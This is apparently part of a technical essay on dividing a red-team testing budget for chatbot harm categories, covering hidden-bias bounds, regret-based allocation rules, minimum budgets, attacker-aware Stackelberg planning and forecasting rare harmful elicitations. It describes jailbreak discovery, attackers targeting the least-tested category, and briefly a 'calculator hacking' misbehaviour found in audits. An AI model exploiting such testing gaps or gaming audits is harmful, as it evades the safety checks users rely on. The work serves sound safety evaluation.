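The most direct evidence about R comes from earlier red-team rounds. Suppose a model had a fraud failure rate of 0.5% in its log and 4% in red-team tests, with the same filters and grader. The odds differ by a factor of 8.3, so R must be at least that large if both rates are exact. R could be larger, because some kinds of prompt may have raised the log's rate while others lowered it.

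*Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) turns the same idea into a statistical test for medicine. The test compares an observational study with a randomised trial of the same treatment and finds the smallest limit on hidden bias at which the trial's result still fits the observational data. This gives only a lower bound on the true bias. The test also allows for sampling error, which matters here. If the 4% came from 8 failures in 200 red-team tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 7.7%, and the factor could be anywhere from 3.4 to 17.

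A factor measured on one model may not fit the next. In OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5, the failure rate on difficult tests was 112 times the rate in simulated traffic for sexual content and 600 times for mental health. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the factors were 74 and 45, so the mental health factor fell about ninefold relative to the one for sexual content. The factors also depend on how often users raise each subject, but that should have changed little between the two models.

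When no earlier round exists, researchers often use recorded traits as benchmarks. They leave out one trait at a time and calculate how strong a hidden bias that would have created. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) does this for the marginal model by finding the Λ that allows the same worst-case error as leaving out a known trait. Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, offers a benchmarking method for carrying results from one population to another, which is closer to the developer's problem. In the fraud example, treating disguise as unrecorded gives a benchmark of 24. A developer who thinks attackers' skill matters about as much as disguise could use 24 for R.

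That comparison is a judgement that the data cannot verify. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) warns that benchmarks do not imply any particular limit on the real hidden factor. Benchmarks are also likely to be too low when the recorded data are thin. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) took a dataset with 22 traits, hid different groups of them, and measured how important the hidden traits were relative to the visible ones. When most traits were hidden, the median ratio of hidden to visible importance was 1.9. Chat logs probably resemble this case because they leave out skill and intent.

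A developer can also ask how much bias would change the decision, instead of choosing a single value. *Comparison of Methods for Sensitivity Analysis of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* defines a finding's sensitivity value as the smallest Γ that overturns it. Kline and Masten (2025), in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, define the breakdown point as the largest imbalance at which a conclusion still holds.

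For two equally weighted categories, the breakdown point has a simple form. Suppose the log-based plan gives the first category a share s of the tests and the second 1 − s. Its variance equals that of an even split when

σ₁²/s + σ₂²/(1 − s) = 2σ₁² + 2σ₂²,

which simplifies to σ₁²/σ₂² = s/(1 − s), unless the plan is itself an even split. Under Neyman allocation, s/(1 − s) is the ratio of the logged standard deviations. When failures are rare, this is the square root of the ratio of the logged failure rates. So if the logged rates differ by a factor of 16, the plan beats an even split as long as the rates under attack differ by more than a factor of 4 in the same direction.

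With D = 2, the developer could be sure of gaining from the log's plan only if the logged rates differed by more than a factor of 16. One category's rate could be twice as high as expected and the other's half as high, which would shrink a 16-fold difference to fourfold. With D = 3, the logged rates would have to differ by more than a factor of 81.

In the earlier comparison of GPT-5.4's results in traffic and on OpenAI's harder prompts, disallowed sexual content was eight times as common in traffic as disallowed violent content. For a division of tests based on those traffic rates to do at least as well as an even split, the rate for sexual content on the harder prompts would have had to be at least 2.8 times the rate for violence. It was less than half the rate for violence, so the traffic-based division would have given a variance about 50% higher than an even split.

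## Choosing an allocation when variances are known only within bounds

Suppose two equally weighted categories have standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.40 and 0.10 to 0.30, which correspond to failure rates of about 4% to 20% and 1% to 10%. The first category probably varies more, but the second might. Rosenman and Owen's method keeps an even split, while Yamin's gives the first category 60% of the tests. Both methods guard against the worst case within these bounds. Their allocations differ because the methods use different benchmarks to judge an allocation.

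A simpler precaution is to minimise the largest possible variance. The variance is largest when every standard deviation is at its upper bound, so the developer would apply the Neyman formula to 0.40 and 0.30 and get a 57/43 split. Yamin objects to criteria of this kind because most of the worst-case variance would be present under any allocation, yet it determines which allocation is chosen. Both methods therefore minimise regret, which is the variance of the chosen allocation minus the variance of a benchmark.

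### Regret against the default

Rosenman and Owen's benchmark is the default allocation, the one the developer would use without the log. Their experiments have a treated and an untreated group in every stratum, so they choose two numbers per stratum and bound each pair of variances with an ellipse. A red team has only one group per category. That removes half the terms and turns each ellipse into an interval, from L_k to U_k on the standard-deviation scale. If the default gives category k m_k tests, the regret for the overall failure rate is

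Σ w_k²σ_k²(1/n_k − 1/m_k).

Rosenman and Owen use w_k instead of w_k² because they add up the errors of separately reported effects. The developer chooses the n_k that minimize the largest regret over all variances within the intervals. The default has zero regret whatever the variances are, so the best plan's largest regret is at most zero. That plan is therefore at least as precise as the default, as long as the bounds hold.

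Take two categories with equal weights and an even split as the default, and let s be the first category's share. Multiplied by 4n to clear the constants, the regret is

σ₁²(1/s − 2) + σ₂²(1/(1 − s) − 2).

If s is above one half, the first bracket is negative and the second is positive, so the regret is largest when σ₁ = L₁ and σ₂ = U₂. If L₁ is no larger than U₂, the second category may vary at least as much as the first, and moving tests to the first category would then raise the variance. The same argument applies with the categories swapped when s is below one half, so the developer should keep the even split whenever the intervals overlap.

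If L₁ is larger than U₂, the best share is the Neyman share for the worst pair:

s = L₁/(L₁ + U₂).

The rule for two categories is therefore to keep the default allocation if the intervals overlap, and otherwise to apply the Neyman formula to their nearest endpoints, L₁ (the lower bound of the higher interval) and U₂ (the upper bound of the lower one). Applying the formula in this way lowers the variance by at least (L₁ − U₂)²/(4n) compared with the default.

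The rule is very cautious. Suppose the model failed on 2% of logged harassment prompts and 0.1% of logged fraud prompts, and the developer sets the ratio bound R to 4. The standard deviation is then at least 0.071 for harassment and at most 0.063 for fraud. These intervals are close but do not overlap, and the rule splits the budget 53/47 between harassment and fraud, whereas plug-in allocation would split it 82/18.

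The developer can drop much of this caution if it expects attackers to raise the odds of failure by a similar factor in every category. The shared factor cancels here too, so for rare failures the intervals only need to cover D, the part of the bias that differs between categories. With D = 2, the same log gives a 69/31 split.

The rule can also use logs that plug-in allocation cannot use safely. With D = 2, it is sure to gain once the logged failure rates differ by a factor of just over 4, while plug-in allocation needs a factor of 16. The rule's threshold is lower because it moves fewer tests when the evidence is weaker.

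### More than two categories

Rosenman and Owen treat the general problem as a game in which the developer picks an allocation and an imaginary opponent then picks the variances within the bounds that make the regret largest. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that moving second gives no advantage if each player chooses from a convex set and the payoff is convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's. The regret meets these conditions because 1/n_k is convex and the variances enter the formula linearly.

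The developer can therefore let the opponent go first. Once the variances are fixed, the developer's best reply is the Neyman allocation, which leaves the opponent to maximise

(Σ w_kσ_k)²/n − Σ w_k²σ_k²/m_k.

Rosenman and Owen prove that their version of this function is concave, so a computer can find the maximum by taking small steps uphill and returning to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it.

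With one group per category there is a shortcut, which their paper does not give. If the default is proportional to the category weights, so that m_k = n·w_k, the expression becomes

−(1/n)[Σ w_kσ_k² − (Σ w_kσ_k)²].

The bracket is the weighted variance of the standard deviations across categories, so the opponent makes the standard deviations as alike as the intervals allow. The solution sets each category's standard deviation to a common level c if its interval contains c, to the lower end if the interval lies wholly above c, and to the upper end if it lies wholly below c. The level c must equal the weighted average of the resulting values, and a spreadsheet can find it by trial and error. The developer then applies the Neyman formula to those values.

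A category that takes the value c keeps its default number of tests. If one value lies inside every interval, all the categories can take it, and the developer keeps the default allocation.

### The test on the Women's Health Initiative

Rosenman and Owen tested their method on the hormone data from the Women's Health Initiative. They formed strata from age (three groups), history of cardiovascular disease (two) and sunlight at the woman's study centre (five), though sunlight had no apparent connection with heart disease. They split the trial in two and used one part to estimate the effect of hormones in each stratum, as a reference. They drew simulated experiments of 1,000 women from the other part and took the pilot variances from the observational study.

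They measured the squared error of the estimated effects for all seven combinations of these traits, at four values of Γ, their limit on hidden bias. The table shows how much the error differed from that under equal allocation for four of the combinations.

| Strata | Plug-in | Γ = 1 | Γ = 1.1 | Γ = 1.5 | Γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (3) | −3.1% | −2.0% | −1.9% | −2.0% | 0.0% |
| Sunlight (5) | +1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
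| Age and disease history (6) | −3.7% | −5.5% | −5.6% | −3.8% | −2.3% |
| All three traits (30) | +2.1% | −1.9% | −2.1% | −1.6% | −0.7% |

Across all the combinations, the regret method's error was between 0 and 5.6% below that of equal allocation. Compared with plug-in allocation, it ranged from 4.1% better, with 30 strata and Γ = 1.1, to 3.2% worse, with three age groups and Γ = 2. Plug-in allocation beat equal allocation in five of the seven combinations. It did worse when the strata were unrelated to the disease and when there were 30 of them, so that each pilot estimate came from fewer women. In both cases, it was allocating according to noise in the pilot estimates. For the sunlight strata, where the log gave no useful information, the regret method returned the equal allocation at every Γ above 1.

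Some of these differences may be chance. In the one example that Rosenman and Owen describe in detail, they averaged squared errors over 1,000 simulated experiments. With only three strata, that average would typically be off by 2% or 3%. The gain of more than 5% with age and disease history is less likely to be chance, and the method never did worse than equal allocation in 28 comparisons. But these comparisons did not test the method against selection bias, because both parts of the study recruited similar women.

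The gains are small partly because the observational data affect only the plan. Rosenman and Miratrix (2022), in *Designing Experiments Toward Shrinkage Estimation*, make this point and propose also using the data to pull the trial's estimates towards the observational ones. Their estimator pulls less when the two disagree. Even so, a red team that used it would move its published failure rates towards those of ordinary users and could no longer guarantee that each rate is correct on average.

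Rosenman and Miratrix also want an experiment to be "detachable", an idea that suits red-teaming better. Researchers can still analyse a detachable experiment alone if the observational data turn out to be wrong or even fraudulent. A plan that sampled nobody from some group, on the assumption that the older data covered it, would not be detachable. A plug-in allocation may not be either, if a misleading log leaves a category with five tests. Rosenman and Owen's rule makes this less likely because it moves tests only as far as the bounds justify.

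### Regret against the oracle

Yamin compares the chosen plan with the oracle allocation, the Neyman allocation for the true variances. A missed opportunity to save tests now counts as regret in the same way as a harmful move. For two equally weighted categories, the regret multiplied by 4n is

σ₁²/s + σ₂²/(1 − s) − (σ₁ + σ₂)² = [(1 − s)σ₁ − sσ₂]² / [s(1 − s)].

For a given s, the expression inside the square rises with σ₁ and falls with σ₂. It is therefore furthest from zero at one of two extremes, where one standard deviation is at its upper end and the other at its lower end. A larger s reduces the regret when the first category is the variable one, and increases it when the second is. The best s makes the two regrets equal, which requires

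(1 − s)U₁ − sL₂ = sU₂ − (1 − s)L₁.

Solving for s gives

s = (L₁ + U₁)/(L₁ + U₁ + L₂ + U₂).

This is the Neyman formula applied to the midpoints of the two intervals. In the opening example the midpoints are 0.30 and 0.20, which gives the 60/40 split.

Yamin also reports the regret at that worst case and calls it a certificate:

(U₁U₂ − L₁L₂)² / [(L₁ + U₁)(L₂ + U₂)].

For the same intervals, the variance under a 60/40 split exceeds the smallest achievable variance by at most 0.042. On the same scale, the smallest achievable variance is 0.25 at both extremes, so the excess is at most 17% at either one. With an even split, the excess could be 36% at one extreme and 4% at the other.

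With more categories there is no general formula, but the problem remains manageable. The regret is a convex function of the variances, so its maximum lies at a corner where every variance is at one end of its interval. The developer looks for the shares q_k that make t as small as possible while

Σ w_k²σ_k²/q_k − (Σ w_kσ_k)² ≤ t

holds at every corner. Yamin solves this problem for experiments with treated and untreated groups in each stratum, and the same program covers a red team with one group per category. Five categories have 32 corners and nine have 512. Standard software can handle either, because every constraint is convex in the shares. Direct enumeration becomes impractical with many categories, since 30 would have about a billion corners.

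### Covering bias as well as noise

Yamin's intervals allow only for sampling noise. The pilot in the main analysis comes from the same population as the experiment, so a larger pilot brings the plan closer to the oracle allocation. A larger log of ordinary users would instead bring the plan closer to the best allocation for ordinary users.

However, the method does not depend on where the intervals come from. Yamin proves that if a set contains the true variances with probability of at least 95%, the certificate computed from it also holds with probability of at least 95%. A developer can therefore use intervals that include sampling error and are widened by R or D. The guarantee then depends on the assumed limit on bias being correct. The guarantee still holds if the developer rounds the test counts to whole numbers and recomputes the certificate for the rounded plan.

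Yamin's treatment of delayed outcomes resembles the problem with logs. A pilot of a job training programme might record earnings after a few months, while the experiment will measure them years later. Yamin proves that without some assumption linking the two outcomes, a valid set of variances must, with high probability, be the entire possible range, however large the pilot is. Yamin proposes a limit ζ on the difference between the short-run and long-run standard deviations, and the planner widens each interval by ζ at both ends. Planning from chatbot logs requires a similar assumption.

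### How Yamin's rule performed

The table compares the rules in two of Yamin's simulated designs. One is the study of callbacks to job applicants, which is the most like red-teaming because its outcome is yes-or-no and its rates are low (6% and 10%). The other is an experiment on reference letters for job seekers, stratified by gender. The entries show how much each rule's variance exceeded the oracle's on average.

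| Pilot size | 30 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Callbacks** | | | | |
| Equal split | 0.84% | 0.84% | 0.84% | 0.84% |
| Plug-in | infinite | infinite | 1.14% | 0.48% |
| Yamin's rule, general intervals | 0.84% | 0.84% | 0.47% | 0.44% |
| Yamin's rule, yes-or-no intervals | 1.52% | 2.10% | 0.95% | 0.44% |
| **Reference letters** | | | | |
| Proportional, half treated | 5.59% | 5.59% | 5.59% | 5.59% |
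| Plug-in | 72.13% | 26.01% | 9.27% | 3.86% |
| Yamin's rule, general intervals | 5.59% | 5.59% | 5.38% | 2.94% |

The general intervals assume only that outcomes lie between 0 and 1. With them, Yamin's rule was at most 0.09 percentage points worse than the default in any design, and it avoided the very large losses of plug-in allocation, mostly because it stayed close to the default. With a pilot of 30, the intervals covered the whole possible range, so the rule returned the default in every design.

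The narrower intervals for yes-or-no outcomes let the rule react sooner, which helped in one design with several treatments. In the callback study, reacting sooner made the results worse, and with a pilot of 100 the rule's loss was more than twice that of an equal split. This average loss does not contradict the rule's guarantee, which concerns the worst case, but it shows that narrower intervals do not always lead to a better allocation when outcomes are rare.

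The certificates were correct in every simulated two-group pilot, but very loose. With a pilot of 500 in the callback study, the median certificate was 0.141, or 48% of the smallest achievable variance, while the actual loss averaged 0.44% of that variance. A developer can take a small certificate as evidence that the plan is good, but a large one is only weak evidence that it is bad.

### How the benchmark decides the plan

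In the opening example the two intervals overlap from 0.20 to 0.30, so Rosenman and Owen's rule keeps the even split. Compared with that split, Yamin's 60/40 split would raise the variance by 12% if the true standard deviations were 0.20 and 0.30, but lower it by 14% if they were 0.40 and 0.10. Someone who counts only losses against the even split will keep it, while someone who also counts missed gains will choose 60/40.

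The difference grows when the bias is proportional, as it is for rare failures. Suppose the log gives standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.10, and each could be too high or too low by up to a factor of f. The midpoint of each interval is the logged value times (f + 1/f)/2. This multiplier is the same for both categories and cancels, so Yamin's rule gives the plug-in split of 67/33 for any f. Only the certificate changes. As a share of the variance the plan would have if the log were right, it rises from 3% at f = 1.2 to 50% at f = 2. Rosenman and Owen's rule gives 58/42 at f = 1.2 and returns to an even split once f reaches 1.41.

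Yamin notes this cancellation for two groups, in a version of the rule for outcomes without a fixed maximum. It also holds for any number of categories. At each corner, some categories are at the upper ends of their ranges and the rest are at the lower ends. Combining each set into one large category shows that no allocation has a smaller worst case than the plug-in one.

Widening every interval by a fixed amount, as with ζ, doesn't move the midpoints either, unless an interval reaches 0 or 0.5, the limits for a standard deviation. The rule's caution in Yamin's simulations came from those limits. With the general intervals and 95% confidence, each group needs at least 142 pilot observations before the rule can give the same allocation as the plug-in plan. Logs usually have far more than that, so for most developers the rule would offer little protection beyond the plug-in plan.

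The limits still matter for categories where failures are common. With logged failure rates of 30% and 2% and R = 4, plug-in allocation gives a 77/23 split. Yamin's rule gives 70/30, because the first category's standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and Rosenman and Owen's rule gives 53/47.

The next table applies both rules to the five categories, using logged failure rates of 2%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.2% and 0.1%, each a tenth of the true rate. Apart from an error factor shared by all categories, each standard deviation may be too high or too low by a factor of up to √2, which corresponds to D = 2. Because of rounding, the last column adds up to one test more than the budget.

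| | Equal split | Rosenman and Owen's rule | Yamin's rule (same as plug-in) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 200 | 286 | 362 |
| Violence | 200 | 203 | 258 |
| Sexual content | 200 | 200 | 183 |
| Self-harm | 200 | 182 | 116 |
| Fraud | 200 | 129 | 82 |
| Change in variance if the true rates are ten times the logged ones | | −13% | −18% |
| Change in variance if the standard deviations are as alike as the bounds allow | | −6% | +3% |

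Rosenman and Owen's rule achieves about 70% of the possible gain when the log's proportions are accurate, and still achieves some gain when they are as misleading as the bounds allow. This is a good trade-off for a developer mainly worried about bias.

The two rules also handle uncertainty differently. Suppose the log suggests a standard deviation of 0.10 in two categories, one uncertain by a factor of 1.2 and the other by a factor of 3. The intervals overlap, so Rosenman and Owen's rule splits the tests evenly. Yamin's rule gives 62% to the less certain category, because dividing and multiplying by a larger factor produces an interval with a higher midpoint. This makes some sense for red-teaming, since a poorly understood category may turn out to vary the most.

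Under both rules, a category whose log shows no failures still gets some tests. If 1,000 logged fraud prompts produced no failures and R is 10, fraud's standard deviation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.168. If the tests are split between fraud and harassment, and harassment has a known standard deviation of 0.40, Yamin's rule would give fraud 17% of them and Rosenman and Owen's would give it 30%. At the true failure rates of 1% for fraud and 20% for harassment, the best share for fraud is 20%.

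A developer can also combine the two benchmarks. Yamin suggests considering only allocations that beat the default at every point within the bounds, and choosing the one with the smallest regret against the oracle. For two categories, the first category's share can then be no larger than

L₁²/(L₁² + U₂²).

With logged failure rates of 2% and 0.1% and D = 2, this limit is 83%. The developer can therefore use the plug-in split of 82/18 and be sure of doing no worse than an even split, whereas Rosenman and Owen's rule allows only 69/31. With R = 4 in each category separately, the limit is 56%. The combined rule suits a developer who trusts the bounds, because it lacks the safety margin that Rosenman and Owen's rule keeps within them.

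That margin is valuable if the bounds are wrong. In the GPT-5.4 example, the order of sexual and violent content reversed on harder prompts, and the bounds would have needed a D of nearly 5 to cover the reversal. If a developer had planned from the traffic rates with D = 2, Yamin's rule would have given sexual content 74% of the tests, the same as the plug-in plan, and the variance would have been about 50% higher than with an even split. The combined rule would have given sexual content 67%, with a variance about 27% higher than the even split's. Rosenman and Owen's rule would have given it 59%, with a variance about 10% higher.

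## Setting minimum budgets for rare and severe harms

A category where the model almost never fails adds very little to the variance of the overall failure rate, so the Neyman formula gives it very few tests. Suppose the fraud failure rate under attack is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, and the developer knows this. Fraud's standard deviation is then 0.01, and it gets 9 of the 1,000 tests. This is sensible for estimating the average, because a developer who skipped fraud and recorded its failure rate as zero would get the overall rate wrong by only 0.002 percentage points.

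Nine tests are too few for a category in which one failure could do great damage. They have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts. They are also too few to reliably detect that the log was misleading. If attackers succeeded 5% of the time, nine tests would find no failures 63% of the time. The developer therefore needs to set a minimum number of tests for such categories before dividing the rest of the budget.

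### How many tests a minimum needs

If a category's failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests find no failures is (1 − p)^n. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the developer needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Detecting a rate of 1 in 100 with 95% probability takes 299 tests. Detecting a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956, about thirty times the whole budget. If each fraud test costs $40, that is $1.2 million.

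The same equation gives the 95% upper limit of about 3/n used earlier for logs without failures.

| Tests, none failed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of detecting a rate of 1 in 100 | Chance of detecting a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | 9% | 0.09% |
| 86 | 3.4% | 58% | 0.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 87% | 2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | over 99.9% | 10% |
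| 30,000 | 0.01% | practically certain | 95% |

Medical researchers know this as the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, and it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age. If a red team runs 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.3%, but the upper bound for fraud, based on the 200 fraud tests among them, is 1.5%.

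*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before trusting a count of zero. In red-teaming, the thoroughness of the search depends largely on the grader. If the grader catches only half the harmful replies, the developer needs about 600 tests instead of 300 to detect a rate of 1 in 100.

The tests must also be independent. Kaur uses a standard correction for prompts written in groups: divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If the developer writes 300 fraud prompts as 30 sets of ten variations and ρ is 0.1, the prompts provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. The correction is only approximate when no test has failed. Kaur counts a hundred attempts by an expert, each building on the last, as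 one trial. Three such campaigns without a success give only a loose upper limit of 63% on the success rate.

But a skilled campaign may provide much more evidence than a single prompt. In an example with invented rates, Kaur considers a campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If it fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If routine prompts succeed once in 1,000 tries against the unsafe model and half as often against the acceptable one, about 4,400 of them would have to fail to provide the same evidence. For a severe harm, a few strong campaigns may therefore be a better use of the minimum budget than thousands of routine prompts. But to know how strong a campaign is, the developer has to try it on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that companies almost never report such results.

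### What minimums cost the other categories

Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak (2023), in *Recursive Neyman Algorithm for Optimum Sample Allocation under Box Constraints*, give a method, with proof, for optimally dividing a sample when each stratum has a minimum and a maximum sample size. With minimums only, the method adds one step to trimming. After raising every category that falls short to its minimum, the developer uses the Neyman formula again to divide the remaining tests among the other categories. This may push another category below its minimum, so the developer repeats the steps until none falls short.

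For example, suppose each of the five categories must get at least 170 tests. The first pass raises self-harm and fraud to 170. This reduces sexual content from 188 tests to 157, so the second pass raises it to 170 too. Of the remaining 490 tests, harassment gets 280 and violence gets 210.

The next table shows the cost of several minimums at the original failure rates, from 20% for harassment to 1% for fraud.

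| | No minimum | 150 in every category | 300 for fraud | 300 each for fraud and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 346 | 305 | 265 | 174 |
| Violence | 259 | 229 | 198 | 131 |
| Sexual content | 188 | 166 | 144 | 95 |
| Self-harm | 121 | 150 | 93 | 300 |
| Fraud | 86 | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| Standard error of overall rate | 0.73 points | 0.75 points | 0.81 points | 0.94 points |
| Increase in variance | | 5% | 22% | 65% |

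A modest minimum reduces precision only slightly, because small departures from the best allocation have little effect. Reserving 300 tests for fraud reduces precision about as much as splitting all the tests equally among the categories. Reserving another 300 for a second category reduces it much more, because that leaves only 400 tests for the three most variable categories. Reserving 300 for each of the five categories would take 1,500 tests, which exceeds the developer's budget of 1,000.

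If fraud failures are extremely rare, the reserved tests contribute almost nothing to the estimate of the overall rate. At a fraud rate of 1 in 10,000, reserving 300 tests raises the variance of that estimate by 40%. The developer should decide whether a 1% upper limit on the fraud rate justifies this loss of precision.

### Attackers who look for the least-tested category

A minimum also protects against attackers who learn where a company tests least. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating evaluation as a Stackelberg security game, in which a defender commits to an allocation of limited resources and an attacker observes it before choosing a target. The US Federal Air Marshals Service and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to plan patrols.

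Suppose a successful fraud attack does ten units of damage, a successful harassment attack does one, and attackers want to do as much damage as possible. If the developer finds and fixes half the possible attacks in each category, attackers will choose fraud, where they expect to do five units of damage. If the developer instead fixes 91% of the fraud attacks and 9% of the harassment attacks, attackers can expect only about 0.9 units from either. In this example, the best division of the budget depends on the damage each type of attack does, not on the failure rates among ordinary users.

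Kim and colleagues have not tested the idea on language models, and they acknowledge that the payoffs are hard to estimate. The calculation also assumes that finding and fixing attacks costs the same in both categories. Still, it shows why a log is a poor basis for leaving a severe category nearly untested. Kim and colleagues also recommend some randomness, because attackers can learn what to avoid from a predictable plan. A developer could keep the minimums fixed and vary which categories and attack methods get the extra tests.

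*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives another argument for minimums. It models repeated rounds in which a developer finds attacks, repairs the weaknesses and keeps earlier repairs working. If each round has at least a chance ε of finding a given unrepaired attack, the chance that the attack still works after t rounds is at most (1 − ε)^t. This has the same form as the rule of three, so if ε is 1%, the developer needs about 300 rounds to be 95% sure of repairing one particular attack. By the paper's formula, the developer needs at most 991 rounds to be 95% sure of repairing all of 1,000 such attacks.

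The guarantee requires every attack to have some chance of being discovered, and attacks in an untested category have none. It also weakens when new attacks keep appearing, for example because a new model accepts longer conversations. The developer will eventually fix any particular attack, but another may still work at any time, so a category that passed its minimum last year needs testing again. Majumdar and Chavan also show that faster repair can shorten the time an attacker has access without making a break-in less likely. Faster repair may be the better investment when testing is unlikely to find the failure first.

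### Estimating an average, limiting uncertainty and finding failures

The Neyman formula is the right rule for estimating an average, and severity weights can turn that average into an estimate of expected damage. The weights also shift tests toward rare categories with severe harms. The standard deviation is roughly the square root of the failure rate, so a category whose failures are 10,000 times rarer than another's gets the same number of tests if its weight is 100 times larger.

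But severity weights can't replace a minimum budget. At a fraud rate of 1 in 10,000, fraud would need 87% of the total weight to get 200 tests, with the other four categories sharing the rest equally. Even if all 200 tests found no failures, the upper limit on the fraud rate would still be 1.5%, or 150 times the assumed rate. And a category whose estimated failure rate is zero would get no tests, whatever its weight.

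A developer who mainly wants to limit the uncertainty in the worst category should start from the highest failure rate they could tolerate in each category. If that rate is t, the minimum budget is about 3/t tests. Tolerating 3% for self-harm and 0.5% for fraud would take 100 and 600 tests. Giving every category the same standard error would not be enough, since fraud got only 30 tests under that rule.

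These minimums assume that no test fails. One failure raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a developer who wants to allow for one failure needs roughly 60% more tests. Checking several categories also makes it more likely that at least one limit is wrong, a problem that *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses for large sets of possible failures. The 99% limits suggested earlier for five categories are about 4.6/n when no test fails.

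Finding new failures calls for another rule, because a hundred repeats of a known jailbreak may help to estimate a rate but reveal nothing new. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) studies this problem for power grids, where operators have minutes to find as many dangerous faults as possible by simulation. Its method uses the Good–Turing estimate to choose among several sources of possible faults. Under this estimate, the chance that the next draw from a source reveals a new dangerous fault is roughly the number of dangerous faults seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws.

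Suppose a red team has run 100 tests on harassment and 100 on fraud. The harassment tests produced 20 failures, all from three jailbreaks that each worked several times. The fraud tests produced two failures, each from a different jailbreak. The estimated chance of finding a new jailbreak is zero for harassment and 2% for fraud, so the next test should go to fraud, even though the harassment tests produced ten times as many failures.

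The method adds a bonus to each estimate, proportional to √(ln(4t)/n_k), where t is the number of the current test and n_k is the number of tests run so far in category k. A category with no failures is therefore tested again once the others have had many more tests. This partly serves as a minimum budget, but it does not guarantee a particular upper limit.

Bubeck and colleagues also compare the method with an equal split, assuming that every source contains the same large number of equally likely cases and that no dangerous case appears in two sources. If the five harm categories met these conditions and the developer tested until undiscovered failures made up less than 0.5% of the prompts in each, the paper's formulas imply that the method would need about 40% fewer tests than an equal split. Real jailbreaks often work in several categories, so the formulas would not apply exactly.

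Software testers use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how much a test run without errors has missed. *STADS* (2018) describes an attempt to crash a program with automatically generated inputs. After 100 hours, about two in every 100 million inputs still took a new path through the program. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no error has appeared yet, the chance of seeing something new is an upper bound on the chance of an error, because the first error would be new. This bound would probably be loose for a chatbot, because its replies vary so much. If 40 of 1,000 harmless replies were each the only one of their kind, the bound would be about 4%, far above the 0.3% from the rule of three.

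### What even a very large log can miss

A large log can reveal rarer failures in ordinary use. Before looking at GPT-5.4's traffic, Williams and colleagues calculated the minimum rate at which a new type of misbehaviour would have to occur for their audit to find it. They assumed that the audit would notice any new type that occurred at least 10 times, and that there would be at most 10 new types. They allowed at most a 5% chance of missing any type above the minimum rate, or 0.5% for each of the 10. With about 700,000 samples, the minimum rate was 0.00286%, or about 20 expected occurrences.

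The rule of three would give 0.0004% for the same sample, about a seventh of that threshold. It applies when a grader already knows what to look for and one case is enough, but recognising a new kind of misbehaviour usually takes several cases. The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic. Little evidence supports the assumption that it would notice every type with 10 occurrences, because the only new type it had to detect in the earlier releases, calculator hacking, was relatively common.

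Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%, and raising that to 95% would take 30 million conversations. A service with a billion conversations a day would have about 100 such failures each day.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

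Direct sampling counts a refusal as a success for the model, but a prompt that the model refuses today might get a harmful reply once in a thousand tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful reply the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for a small set of prompts and use the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

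The forecast relies on each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplying −ln p by roughly the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically succeeds 0.01% of the time and the worst of 1,000 succeeds 0.1% of the time. The values of −ln p are then 9.2 and 6.9, so the factor is 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 5.2 for 10,000 prompts, or a success rate of 0.56%, and once more gives 3.9 for 100,000 prompts, or 2.1%. Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in their sample.

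They tested it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-case probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, the share rose to 86%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer.

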